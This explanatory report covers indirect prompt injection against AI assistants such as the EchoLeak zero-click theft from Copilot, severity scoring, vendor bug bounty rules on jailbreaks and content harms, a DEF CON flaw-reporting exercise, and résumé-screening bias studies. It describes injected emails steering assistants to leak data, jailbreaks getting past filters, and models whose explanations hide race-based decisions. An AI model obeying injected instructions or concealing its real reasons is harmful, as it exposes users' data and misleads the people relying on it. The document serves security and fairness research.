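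Training-based defenses try to make the model ignore the attacker. A developer can fine-tune the model on pairs of malicious and harmless texts, or use a second model to detect instructions that didn't come from the user. The classifier that failed in this case used the same approach. Ravia notes that good collections of real injections are scarce, which leaves little data for training such classifiers.

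One popular remedy is to mark external text with tags and tell the model never to obey anything inside them. Reddy and Gujral propose this as a hard separation between trusted and untrusted content, and write that it could have blocked EchoLeak. But in their table of defences, they expect it to fail against the zero-click theft itself. The table seems right, because the tags work only if the model follows that instruction. Tagging is therefore still an instruction to the model rather than a limit on data flow, such as leaving the email out of the model's input.

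(They ran no experiments, so all the ratings in that table are expectations. It rates a strict list of permitted servers as effective against the theft, and also a rule that a person must approve the use of external content.)

If a limit on data flow works, the application cannot send anything outside, no matter how the model responds to an email. Training the model to resist injections only makes them less likely to succeed. Suppose training reduces an injection's chance of success from 20 percent to 0.1 percent, and an attacker sends one email to each of 5,000 employees. If every email reaches the model, the attacker can still expect about five successes.

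The guarantee from design, though, covers only the routes that the engineers thought of, and only if they built the barrier correctly. Microsoft's list of permitted servers was one such barrier, and it had a gap. An engineer can find and close a gap like that, but when a model follows one injection in a thousand, there may be no single fault to repair.

Limits on data flow also make the assistant less useful. If it ignores external email, it can't summarise a customer's complaint. Blocking the route by which data leaves protects only confidentiality. An injected email could still make the assistant give an employee the wrong account number for a payment, and she would then send the money herself. To prevent harm that reaches people through the answer, the application has to keep the attacker's text away from the model, check the answer, or rely on the model's training.

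It makes sense to first block the routes by which data can leave, then reduce the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and use training to address the remaining risk. Who can make these changes depends on who built the application. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no setting available to Copilot's customers would have prevented the attack, so they depended on Microsoft. The bank is in a better position with its own assistant because it decides which documents reach the model and where the answers can go.

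### Scoring the severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws. In version 3.1, an analyst rates eight factors. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether another person has to do something. Three describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

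GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two scores for EchoLeak, one from Microsoft and one from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. The table also includes a score for indirect prompt injection in general, from *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024).

| Factor | EchoLeak, by Microsoft | EchoLeak, by the NVD | Indirect injection, by Mansour Bahar and Wazan |
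|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Network | Network | Network |
| Complexity | Low | Low | High |
| Privileges required | None | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None | Required |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality loss | High | High | Low |
| Integrity loss | Low | None | High |
| Availability loss | None | None | None |
| **Score** | **9.3** | **7.5** | **5.9** |

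CVSS converts the ratings into an exploitability score and an impact score. The final score is their sum, unless the scope has changed, in which case the formula calculates impact slightly differently and multiplies the sum by 1.08. Results are rounded up to one decimal place and cannot exceed 10. Exploitability is 3.9 in both assessments of EchoLeak. The NVD's impact score is 3.6, so its total is 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. Microsoft's is 4.7, which gives 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.3.

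The two scores differ only in their ratings for scope, which accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points, and integrity, which accounts for the other 0.7. Microsoft's rating for scope seems better, since a flaw in the assistant exposed mailboxes and files that were otherwise secure. A company that fixes only critical flaws immediately would have treated EchoLeak as urgent under one score but not the other.

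The rating for user interaction is also debatable. The employee has to ask Copilot something before the attack can work, but she would do that anyway. This rating affects the CVSS score. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory of 4 June on another flaw, has the same ratings as the NVD's assessment of EchoLeak except that user interaction is required, and the score is 6.5 instead of 7.5. A score of 6.5 is only medium in CVSS, but Microsoft classified the flaw as critical on its own severity scale.

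CVSS has no factor for harm to people. If a flaw causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, its score is 0. An assistant that demeans customers or steers some of them away from loans would score 0, unless the analyst stretched "integrity" to cover bad answers.

### Four scoring schemes and 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether such schemes can tell attacks on language models apart. They used CVSS and three other schemes to score 56 attacks, eight from each of seven classes, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning. DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating use numerical ratings for factors such as damage and the attacker's skill. SSVC sorts flaws by how soon someone should act.

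Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) rated each factor. The researchers averaged the ratings, reviewed the models' reasoning, and then measured how much each factor varied within a class of attacks. They used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for numerical ratings and entropy for categorical ones. Entropy is zero when every attack gets the same rating.

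Most factors varied little across the attacks. DREAD's damage rating had a coefficient of variation below 10 percent in five of the seven classes. The attacker's position in CVSS was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and 53 had a published demonstration under SSVC. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the schemes are inadequate for attacks on language models, and that new ones should account for effects such as misinformation and biased output, and for how often an attack succeeds.

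The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The total CVSS scores varied more than the single factors, ranging from 5.3 to 9.3 overall and from 5.9 to 9.3 among the eight prompt injections. A factor that hardly varies may also be correct, since nearly all these attacks do come over a network. The main test is whether the scores rank the more harmful attacks higher, but that would require an independent measure of harm, which the study didn't have.

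The scoring method may have created some of the uniformity. GPT-4o gave two different attacks identical OWASP ratings until the researchers asked for distinct ones. Averaging three models' ratings also pulls extreme values towards the middle. When the researchers checked the method on nine known vulnerabilities, the CVSS ratings mostly matched the official ones, but those dated from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have seen them in training. Some totals also look wrong. Two jailbreaks are listed with a CVSS score of 7.2, although the formula gives 5.8 for the ratings shown.

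Mansour Bahar and Wazan's rating of indirect injection differs from Microsoft's rating of EchoLeak on five of the eight factors, even though EchoLeak was an indirect injection. They scored a technique, while Microsoft scored a flaw in one product with access to a company's mail and files. The technique has no fixed severity, because the damage depends on what data the application can read and where it can send that data. A tester who finds that the bank's assistant follows injected instructions should therefore score what those instructions could achieve in that assistant.

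### Similar flaws in 2026

Flaws of this kind kept appearing through 2026, at least in Microsoft's assistants. On 7 May, four weeks before the advisory on the flaw that scored 6.5, Microsoft published one on another information disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw that could have allowed data theft after one click. In August the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that let Copilot leak sensitive data (TechRadar, *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*). Its CVSS score was 8.8 (Cybersecurity Advisors Network, *Week 35*, 2026). The closest match to EchoLeak came on 3 December, when *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three more zero-click ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works in the team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks.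 Microsoft had fixed all three by 15 November, and *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports no known exploitation. It also reports that a documented block on outgoing traffic didn't work, so a design-level fix had failed again. The team concluded that "too little progress has been made" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). These cases can't show whether Copilot is worse than its competitors, since a widely used product with access to company mail attracts more researchers.

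## Microsoft, Google and OpenAI: which findings count as security bugs

Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a vulnerability in its AI assistant, a public reference number and a critical severity score. It would probably have given neither to a report that the assistant had given a biased answer to an ordinary question, even though its own testers look for both kinds of failure. Google and OpenAI make similar distinctions. This affects which failures outside researchers look for, since the companies pay thousands of dollars for some findings and nothing for others.

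### How Microsoft's red team describes a failure

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to look for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. By October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team records its findings.

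Each record names the system under test, the actor (the person the testers imitate), the tactics and techniques used, the weakness that made the failure possible, and the impact. In one example, a scammer (the actor) sends an email with hidden instructions to an assistant that summarises mail (the system), and the assistant shows the user a malicious link. The tactic is indirect prompt injection, and the weakness is that models often can't tell instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

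The scheme "does not assume adversarial intent", so the actor can also be an ordinary user. It divides impacts into security, such as the theft or manipulation of data, and safety, such as hate speech or content that encourages self-harm. Because the actor and the impact are separate entries, the team can record both an accident that destroys data and an attack that produces hateful text.

In one of the security cases, an application that used generative AI to process video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a crafted file that made the service send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't normally reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network, and didn't need to change the model.

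In a case about ordinary users, the testers looked for gender bias in an image generator. They wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the images by hand. With 50 images per prompt, the margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points, so the test could reveal a strong stereotype but might miss a mild one.

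The scheme's vocabulary still comes from attacks. In another case, the testers played users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one. The record lists their technique as role-play, under the tactic "defense evasion". These terms describe the testers reasonably well, but not real grieving users, who aren't trying to evade any defenses.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking. Benchmarks test many models on the same questions, which makes the models easy to compare, but they measure only harms that their designers already knew about. Red teaming takes far more human effort but can find new harms, or harms specific to one product, which may then lead to new benchmarks. At Microsoft, other teams run the benchmarks. The two methods overlap in the image test, where the testers measured a rate. However, they chose the prompts themselves, so the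 rate can't be used to estimate how many of Microsoft's users see a stereotyped image.

They also compare a user who jailbreaks a system to get harmful content with one who gets the same content by accident. They write that the accident is "probably worse", yet most research on AI safety assumes an attacker.

### What Microsoft's vulnerability desk accepts

The Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives reports of flaws from outsiders, announced its first severity scale for AI in August 2023, in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The current version of the scale, which is undated, treats vulnerabilities and content separately.

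Microsoft rates a vulnerability by its effect on security. A prompt injection is rated "critical" if the attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, without the victim doing anything. It is rated "important", the next level down, if the victim has to click something. The rating for a leak of training data depends on how confidential the data is. Getting an assistant to reveal its system instructions doesn't count as a vulnerability.

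Microsoft gives content issues no severity rating. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, considering factors such as how detailed the answer is and whether the same information is available elsewhere. The categories include hate speech, self-harm and fairness. Fairness covers unequal treatment or worse service because of a person's demographic group, so it would include a bank assistant that steers people with foreign-sounding names away from loans. The false information category is narrower. It covers content that someone created to deceive or manipulate the public, so a made-up transfer fee doesn't fit, although Microsoft notes that its list isn't complete.

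The rewards follow the same division. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, covers the consumer versions of Copilot and pays between $250 and $30,000. A flaw that discloses information can earn up to $12,000. The program normally pays nothing for content issues or for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Researchers can still report content issues through the same portal by selecting "AI derived harm".

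Microsoft doesn't follow the CIA triad exactly when it pays, because the programme also excludes denial-of-service attacks, which threaten availability.

Cloud companies used to keep quiet about flaws they could fix without their customers' help. In *Toward greater transparency* (June 2024), Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE numbers, which are public reference numbers for security flaws, for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. Microsoft later issued *CVE-2026-42824* for a data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, explaining that the number's purpose is "to provide further transparency".

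There is much less public information about content reports. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* page for AI safety listed one researcher, credited in January 2025 without a reference number. This may be because few people report such problems, or because few reports lead to a fix that Microsoft credits.

### Google's and OpenAI's rules

Google began paying for bugs in generative AI in October 2023, with jailbreaks out of scope. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reports that Google received more than 140 submissions in the first year and paid over $50,000. About one submission in six led to a fix, a rate similar to that of Google's other programmes.

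Google announced a separate reward programme for AI on 6 October 2025, in Kotsovinos and Flynn's *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025). Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues remained outside the scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, though Google encourages people to report them. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds hallucinations to the exclusions.

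The exclusion of prompt injections probably applies only to those that change nothing but the content of an answer, though its literal wording would also rule out a flaw like EchoLeak. SecurityWeek describes the excluded reports as content-related, and the programme exists to find security problems. A researcher would therefore need to report what the injection achieved, such as the theft of someone's email.

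OpenAI has two public programmes. One pays for conventional security flaws, up to $100,000 according to DIGIT. The other, launched on 25 March 2026, covers safety and abuse risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Its top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

OpenAI's safety programme accepts cases in which an outsider's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. So OpenAI may handle a finding as a safety issue when Microsoft would rate it as a critical vulnerability. The programme excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI specifically mentions those that only make the model use rude language. OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws if they directly harm users and have a specific remedy.

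OpenAI requires the takeover to work at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check but is a poor measure of danger, since an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. The two programmes can pass reports to each other, so the security team might still accept a report that misses the threshold.

Under the policy OpenAI (2025) published on 20 November, a flaw must threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability to get a CVE number. Jailbreaks and hallucinations don't qualify. OpenAI also generally doesn't issue CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers.

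### Three findings under each company's rules

Suppose a researcher finds the same three faults in assistants from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. An email from a stranger makes the assistant send out another user's private data. A jailbreak makes it write hateful text in the researcher's own chat window. It also gives less helpful answers about loans to ordinary users with foreign-sounding names.

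| Finding | Company | Who receives it | Does it pay? | Public identifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked private data | Microsoft | Security Response Center | Yes, if a bounty covers the product | Yes, if critical |
| | Google | AI reward programme | Yes, if it qualifies as a security bug | Unclear |
| | OpenAI | Safety or security programme | Yes, if it meets that programme's rules | Generally only for software that OpenAI distributes |
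| Hateful text after a jailbreak | Microsoft | Security Response Center, as "AI derived harm" | Normally not | Probably not |
| | Google | Google, outside the reward programme | No | Probably not |
| | OpenAI | OpenAI's channels for model behaviour | No | No |
| Biased answer to an ordinary question | Microsoft | Security Response Center, as "AI derived harm" | Normally not | Probably not |
| | Google | Google, outside the reward programme | Probably not | Probably not |
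| | OpenAI | OpenAI's channels for model behaviour | Only as an exception | No |

A leak with a public identifier (a CVE number) isn't necessarily severe. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* describes a flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser that could expose a user's browsing history. OpenAI rated it medium, at 6.0 out of 10, but users needed to know about it because they had to install an update. A worse leak on ChatGPT's servers might get no CVE number. Counting CVE numbers would therefore make Microsoft's assistants look worse than OpenAI's partly because Microsoft discloses more.

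The bounty rules treat the biased answer much like the jailbreak, although the biased answer harms someone who did nothing unusual. Microsoft's red team thinks harm to an ordinary user is probably worse.

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

Under the definition behind CVE numbers, a jailbreak usually isn't a vulnerability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a number. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether a number for that particular model would help its users fix something, or would only record a kind of weakness that all models have. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. It classes bias, memorised training data and susceptibility to adversarial prompts as statistical behaviours of models.

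If an attack on a model leads to a data leak, NVIDIA holds the surrounding application responsible. It compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault lies in the application that passes on a visitor's raw input. The possible exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned, because the backdoor is in specific files that users can identify and replace. (NVIDIA evidently uses the word more broadly when it calls garak a vulnerability scanner.)

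This reasoning works well for a jailbreak that gets the bank's assistant to read out a stranger's balance, because the ownership check would prevent that. It works less well for a jailbreak that produces hateful text, because no such check exists and nothing confidential has leaked. The CIA triad covers this second jailbreak only if one adds misuse to it, as Vassilev and colleagues do.

Some developers pay for jailbreaks anyway when the possible harm is serious enough. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000. An earlier version of the challenge, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), required one prompt that would get the model to answer all ten set questions on biology and chemistry. Applicants need OpenAI's approval and must sign a confidentiality agreement. A company that fixes the questions in advance, as OpenAI did,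 can judge jailbreak reports by a clear rule. OpenAI could do the same for hate speech, so its decision not to pay for hateful text probably also reflects how serious it considers the harm.

Anthropic, another AI developer, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, it announced the plan on 30 June 2026. Earlier that month US export controls had forced it to suspend its Fable 5 model, after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way past the model's safeguards. The scale has four criteria:

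- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find the technique

A jailbreak that produces hateful text would probably score low on the first criterion, since people can write such text without a model. Resilient Cyber objects that the four criteria leave out what the jailbroken model can access, such as a company's servers.

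### The reasons for excluding content findings

One harmful answer is weak evidence of how often a system gives such answers. One researcher might get a single hateful reply from 1,000 prompts, while another might find a prompt that produces one half the time. If each submits one screenshot, the two reports look equally serious.

The company may not be able to tell them apart either. Brown and Jaycox describe Google staff who try to reproduce a report and fail. The staff can't know whether the report is wrong, whether they are doing something wrong, or whether the failure "just happens about once every hundred times". At that rate, a reviewer who tried 20 times would have about an 82 percent chance of never seeing the failure (0.99²⁰).

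Bullwinkel and colleagues give two more reasons why such harms are hard to assess. Nobody understands large models well enough to know why a prompt produced harmful content or which other prompts would do the same. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, so reviewers need a detailed policy. Conventional vulnerabilities, by contrast, are usually reproducible and easy to explain.

Uncertainty about rates can't be the whole explanation, though, because a prompt injection that leaks data may also work only sometimes. Even a single leak is worth reporting because the company learns of a route it can close, but it often learns little from a single jailbreak because it already knows that some jailbreaks work.

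A better reason not to count jailbreaks as security bugs is that no single patch fixes them. OpenAI wrote in its July 2024 bounty rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Brown and Jaycox add that the number of possible jailbreaks for a model may be infinite. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug. A jailbreak also usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it.

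Most of these points apply better to jailbreaks than to bias. Biased answers reach ordinary users in their own sessions. Duplicate reports of bias are also easier to recognise, since two reports that the assistant steers people with foreign-sounding names away from loans plainly concern the same problem. Bias still requires a long investigation, but that is a reason to use a different kind of report, with more evidence than a screenshot.

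Microsoft accepts content reports through its portal, and OpenAI's 2024 rules directed people to a form for feedback on model behaviour, although critics object that the exclusions leave such flaws with no reporting channel. But these reports usually earn no money and receive no public identifying number, and a company that builds on the same model may never hear of the flaw. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI flaws in general lack the established culture of disclosure that exists for vulnerabilities. It calls for a public database of AI flaw reports, similar to the one for software vulnerabilities.

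### Flaw reports at DEF CON 32

McGregor and colleagues tested an alternative at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 in August 2024. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran behind a filter called WildGuard. The organisers defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. They set out that intent in a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious.

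A report had to describe an important problem, give evidence for it and show that it contradicted the model card. One bad answer was usually not enough, because the organisers wanted proof of a systematic failure. Suppose the bank's documentation promised that its assistant would refuse at least 99 percent of requests for hateful text. One hateful answer would be consistent with that promise, but 14 hateful answers to 200 requests chosen in advance would show that the bank had broken it, since a 1 percent failure rate would produce only about two.

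The same method works for bias. If the bank promised equal treatment, a tester could report that the assistant sent the loan link to 60 of 100 customers with local-sounding names and 45 of 100 with foreign-sounding names. If the assistant treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 3 times in 100.

Participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they contained a single example of a known type of failure. During the first day, the organisers added a $50 reward for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 reward for systematic failures. Participants then began mass-producing single jailbreaks, so by the end of that day these no longer qualified for the $50.

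One participant, a security engineer, first submitted single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the reviewers rejected them. After several conversations with the reviewers, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and he earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. His progress supports the view that researchers can learn to produce statistical evidence, though he had reviewers in the same room to help him.

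Another participant, a policy researcher, found a flaw without attacking the model. The model card implied that OLMo suited all common uses, so the researcher asked it for legal advice. OLMo readily gave advice, some of which was wrong or made up. The organisers changed the model card to exclude legal advice.

McGregor and colleagues expect this change to make harm much less likely among responsible users, and mention two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers that cited non-existent cases. Their expectation seems optimistic, because the new wording doesn't stop the model from giving legal advice and can help only people who read the model card.

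The exercise also revealed a content problem. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse. OLMo didn't always follow that instruction, which made jailbreaks easier. The organisers had not intended the setting to be so permissive. Replacing that step with a guaranteed refusal wouldn't stop every jailbreak, but it would be a specific repair of the kind that OpenAI considered unavailable for model safety issues.

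The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. Each review resembled a small peer review, and some required a lawyer or another specialist. A company with millions of users would need many more reviewers, or a way to filter reports by the sender's track record, as commercial bounty platforms do.

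Even with these rules, most reports were about getting past the guardrails, probably because the participants were hackers. A company that wants reports of bias or false answers would have to recruit people who look for them.

The method also depends on what the developer promises. The Allen Institute made ambitious claims so that people could disprove them, but a company that pays for each disproved claim has a reason to promise little. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers could list the uses they support and treat all others as unsupported. That would tell customers more than a general claim does, but nobody could then report a bias in an unsupported use as a flaw, because it would not contradict the documentation.

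## Résumé screening: measuring bias when nobody is attacking

The reviewers at DEF CON wanted proof of a systematic failure, which a single bad answer can't provide. Economists who study discrimination by employers had the same problem and solved it by sending out pairs of fictitious job applications, identical except for a sign of the applicant's sex or race, usually the name. If one group gets more interview invitations over many pairs, and chance can't explain the difference, the name is the cause.

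Researchers now run the same test on language models. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a maker of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Counting the pairs that differ

Suppose the bank uses a language model to decide which job applicants to interview. Testers take 500 résumés, make two copies of each, one with a local-sounding name and one with a foreign-sounding name, and submit every copy separately. The model selects 310 of the résumés with local-sounding names (62 percent) and 280 of those with foreign-sounding names (56 percent), a gap of 6 percentage points.

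How much the bank can trust that gap depends on how often the model gave the two copies of a résumé different answers. Here are two models that would both produce 62 and 56 percent:

| Decision on the pair | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 270 | 175 |
| Yes only to the local-sounding name (b) | 40 | 135 |
| Yes only to the foreign-sounding name (c) | 10 | 105 |
| No to both | 180 | 85 |

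The steady model decided differently in only 50 pairs, and 40 of those favoured the local-sounding name. If names made no difference, the 50 would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The erratic model's 240 differing pairs split 135 to 105, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6 times in 100.

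The 95 percent margin of error for the gap, with n pairs, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

For the steady model this gives 2.7 points, so the true gap is probably between 3.3 and 8.7. For the erratic model it gives about 6 points, so the true gap could be from roughly 0 to 12. A tester who recorded only the two percentages would have to treat the groups as unrelated and get the wide range for both models.

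McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, uses the same two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. The steady model scores 16.8 and the erratic one 3.5.

Real models show the same pattern. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-oss-120b both favoured Black-sounding names by 0.16 points, but Llama's decisions differed within 895 pairs and GPT-oss's within 2,803. GPT-oss's range of uncertainty is therefore nearly twice as wide.

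Erratic decisions are also why one pair proves so little. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Testers can measure this noise by including pairs in which both names belong to the same group.

### What happened when the prompts became realistic

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether reassuring results from bare résumé prompts still hold when the prompts include details that a real employer would add. They used 111 information technology résumés, with names and pronouns that signalled race and sex, and tested four commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and four open models from Google and Mistral. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not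 to discriminate, and the main results average over the four instructions.

With bare prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants was about 2 percentage points or less in the open models. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The gap rose from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, though the gaps between the sexes were usually smaller. The paper's headline figure is a gap of up to 12 points, but some combinations of model, context and instruction produced gaps of up to 15.

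The bias was hard to predict. It disappeared when the commercial models had to write a short explanation before answering, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page was the cause, but the bias stayed about the same size after they deleted that language.

Differences in overall acceptance rates may explain some of the change. The open models accepted between 86 and 95 percent of applicants with bare prompts, and 40 to 83 percent with company details. When a model accepts nearly everyone, its acceptance rates can't differ as much between groups. The bare test is still a poor guide to what will happen in practice, because almost everybody passes it and employers use screening tools to turn people away.

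Removing names from the résumés would not have eliminated the bias. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges.

Reading the models' explanations didn't help either. In one setup, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex. It accepted a résumé from "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker". Both explanations listed the military background and unpolished format as concerns, but only Baker's gave them as grounds for rejection.

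### Anti-bias instructions and internal edits

The prompts already contained instructions not to discriminate when these gaps appeared. One instruction explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. So an employer who adds such an instruction and sees a good result on a bare test can't assume that the instruction will keep working.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changes inside the open models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. They compared the average activations for texts about Black and White people, and used the difference to find a direction that tracks race. They found another for sex in the same way. As the model reads a résumé, the edit moves its activations to the midpoint along each direction:

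v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

Here v is the activation, u is the unit-length direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. With this edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also removed most of the bias that came from college affiliations. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

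The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain the full 13.5-point rise. Raising one group to the other's level moves the overall rate by only half the gap between them, which is 7.5 points even for a gap of 15. The edited model had apparently become more lenient with everyone. The bank also couldn't use this method on a model it rents, because it has no access to the activations.

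### Why the studies of 2026 disagree

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, using profiles that stated each candidate's race, sex and disability. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used names alone and tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate what a candidate should earn.

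| Study | Decision | Effect of race | Effect of sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview, with company details | Up to 12 points in the headline results, in favour of Black applicants | In favour of women, generally by less |
| Gao and colleagues | Phone screen | 2023 model: 2.1 points in favour of White applicants. Later models: none, or up to 3.0 points in favour of Black applicants | 2023 model: 1.9 points in favour of men. Later models: none, or up to 5.8 points in favour of women |
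| Wang and colleagues | Hiring | Black candidates selected 8 percent more often | Women selected 13 percent more often |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating, shortlisting and ranking | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Varies between models | Estimates for men 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher |

(The percentages from Wang and colleagues are relative. If a model selects 40 percent of men, "13 percent more often" means about 45 percent of women.)

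The age of the model explains part of the disagreement. The 2023 model favoured White applicants and men, and researchers at the University of Washington (2024) found that three models of that period preferred white-associated names 85 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues traced the later reversal to post-training, the stage at which developers adapt a model to human preferences. Post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. The finished models selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often. The gaps may have narrowed since then. GPT-5.4-mini showed none on race or sex, and across Vohra and Ravikiran's five models the shortlisting gap was 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero.

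The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. GPT-4o-mini invited women 1.85 points more often than men in Gao and colleagues' test, but in Keita and colleagues' test its salary estimates averaged $899 higher for the male version of a résumé. A bank that used this model for both decisions might interview more women and then offer them less. Part of the salary gap came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones "empathetic". With identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert.

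Averages can hide gaps completely. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment covering 98 occupations in which the overall gap between men and women was near zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found the same problem in real hiring data. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, they studied 4 million applications assessed by one vendor's algorithms, and the harm to Black and Asian applicants emerged only when they analysed each position separately. The bank should therefore test the tool for each job it fills, which takes many more pairs.

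Vohra and Ravikiran's result is the most encouraging, but they used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with those. We don't yet know whether current models stay even-handed when a prompt contains an employer's own instructions. Gao and colleagues included the firm, job title and location, and found much smaller gaps than Karvonen and Marks did, so context doesn't always have a large effect.

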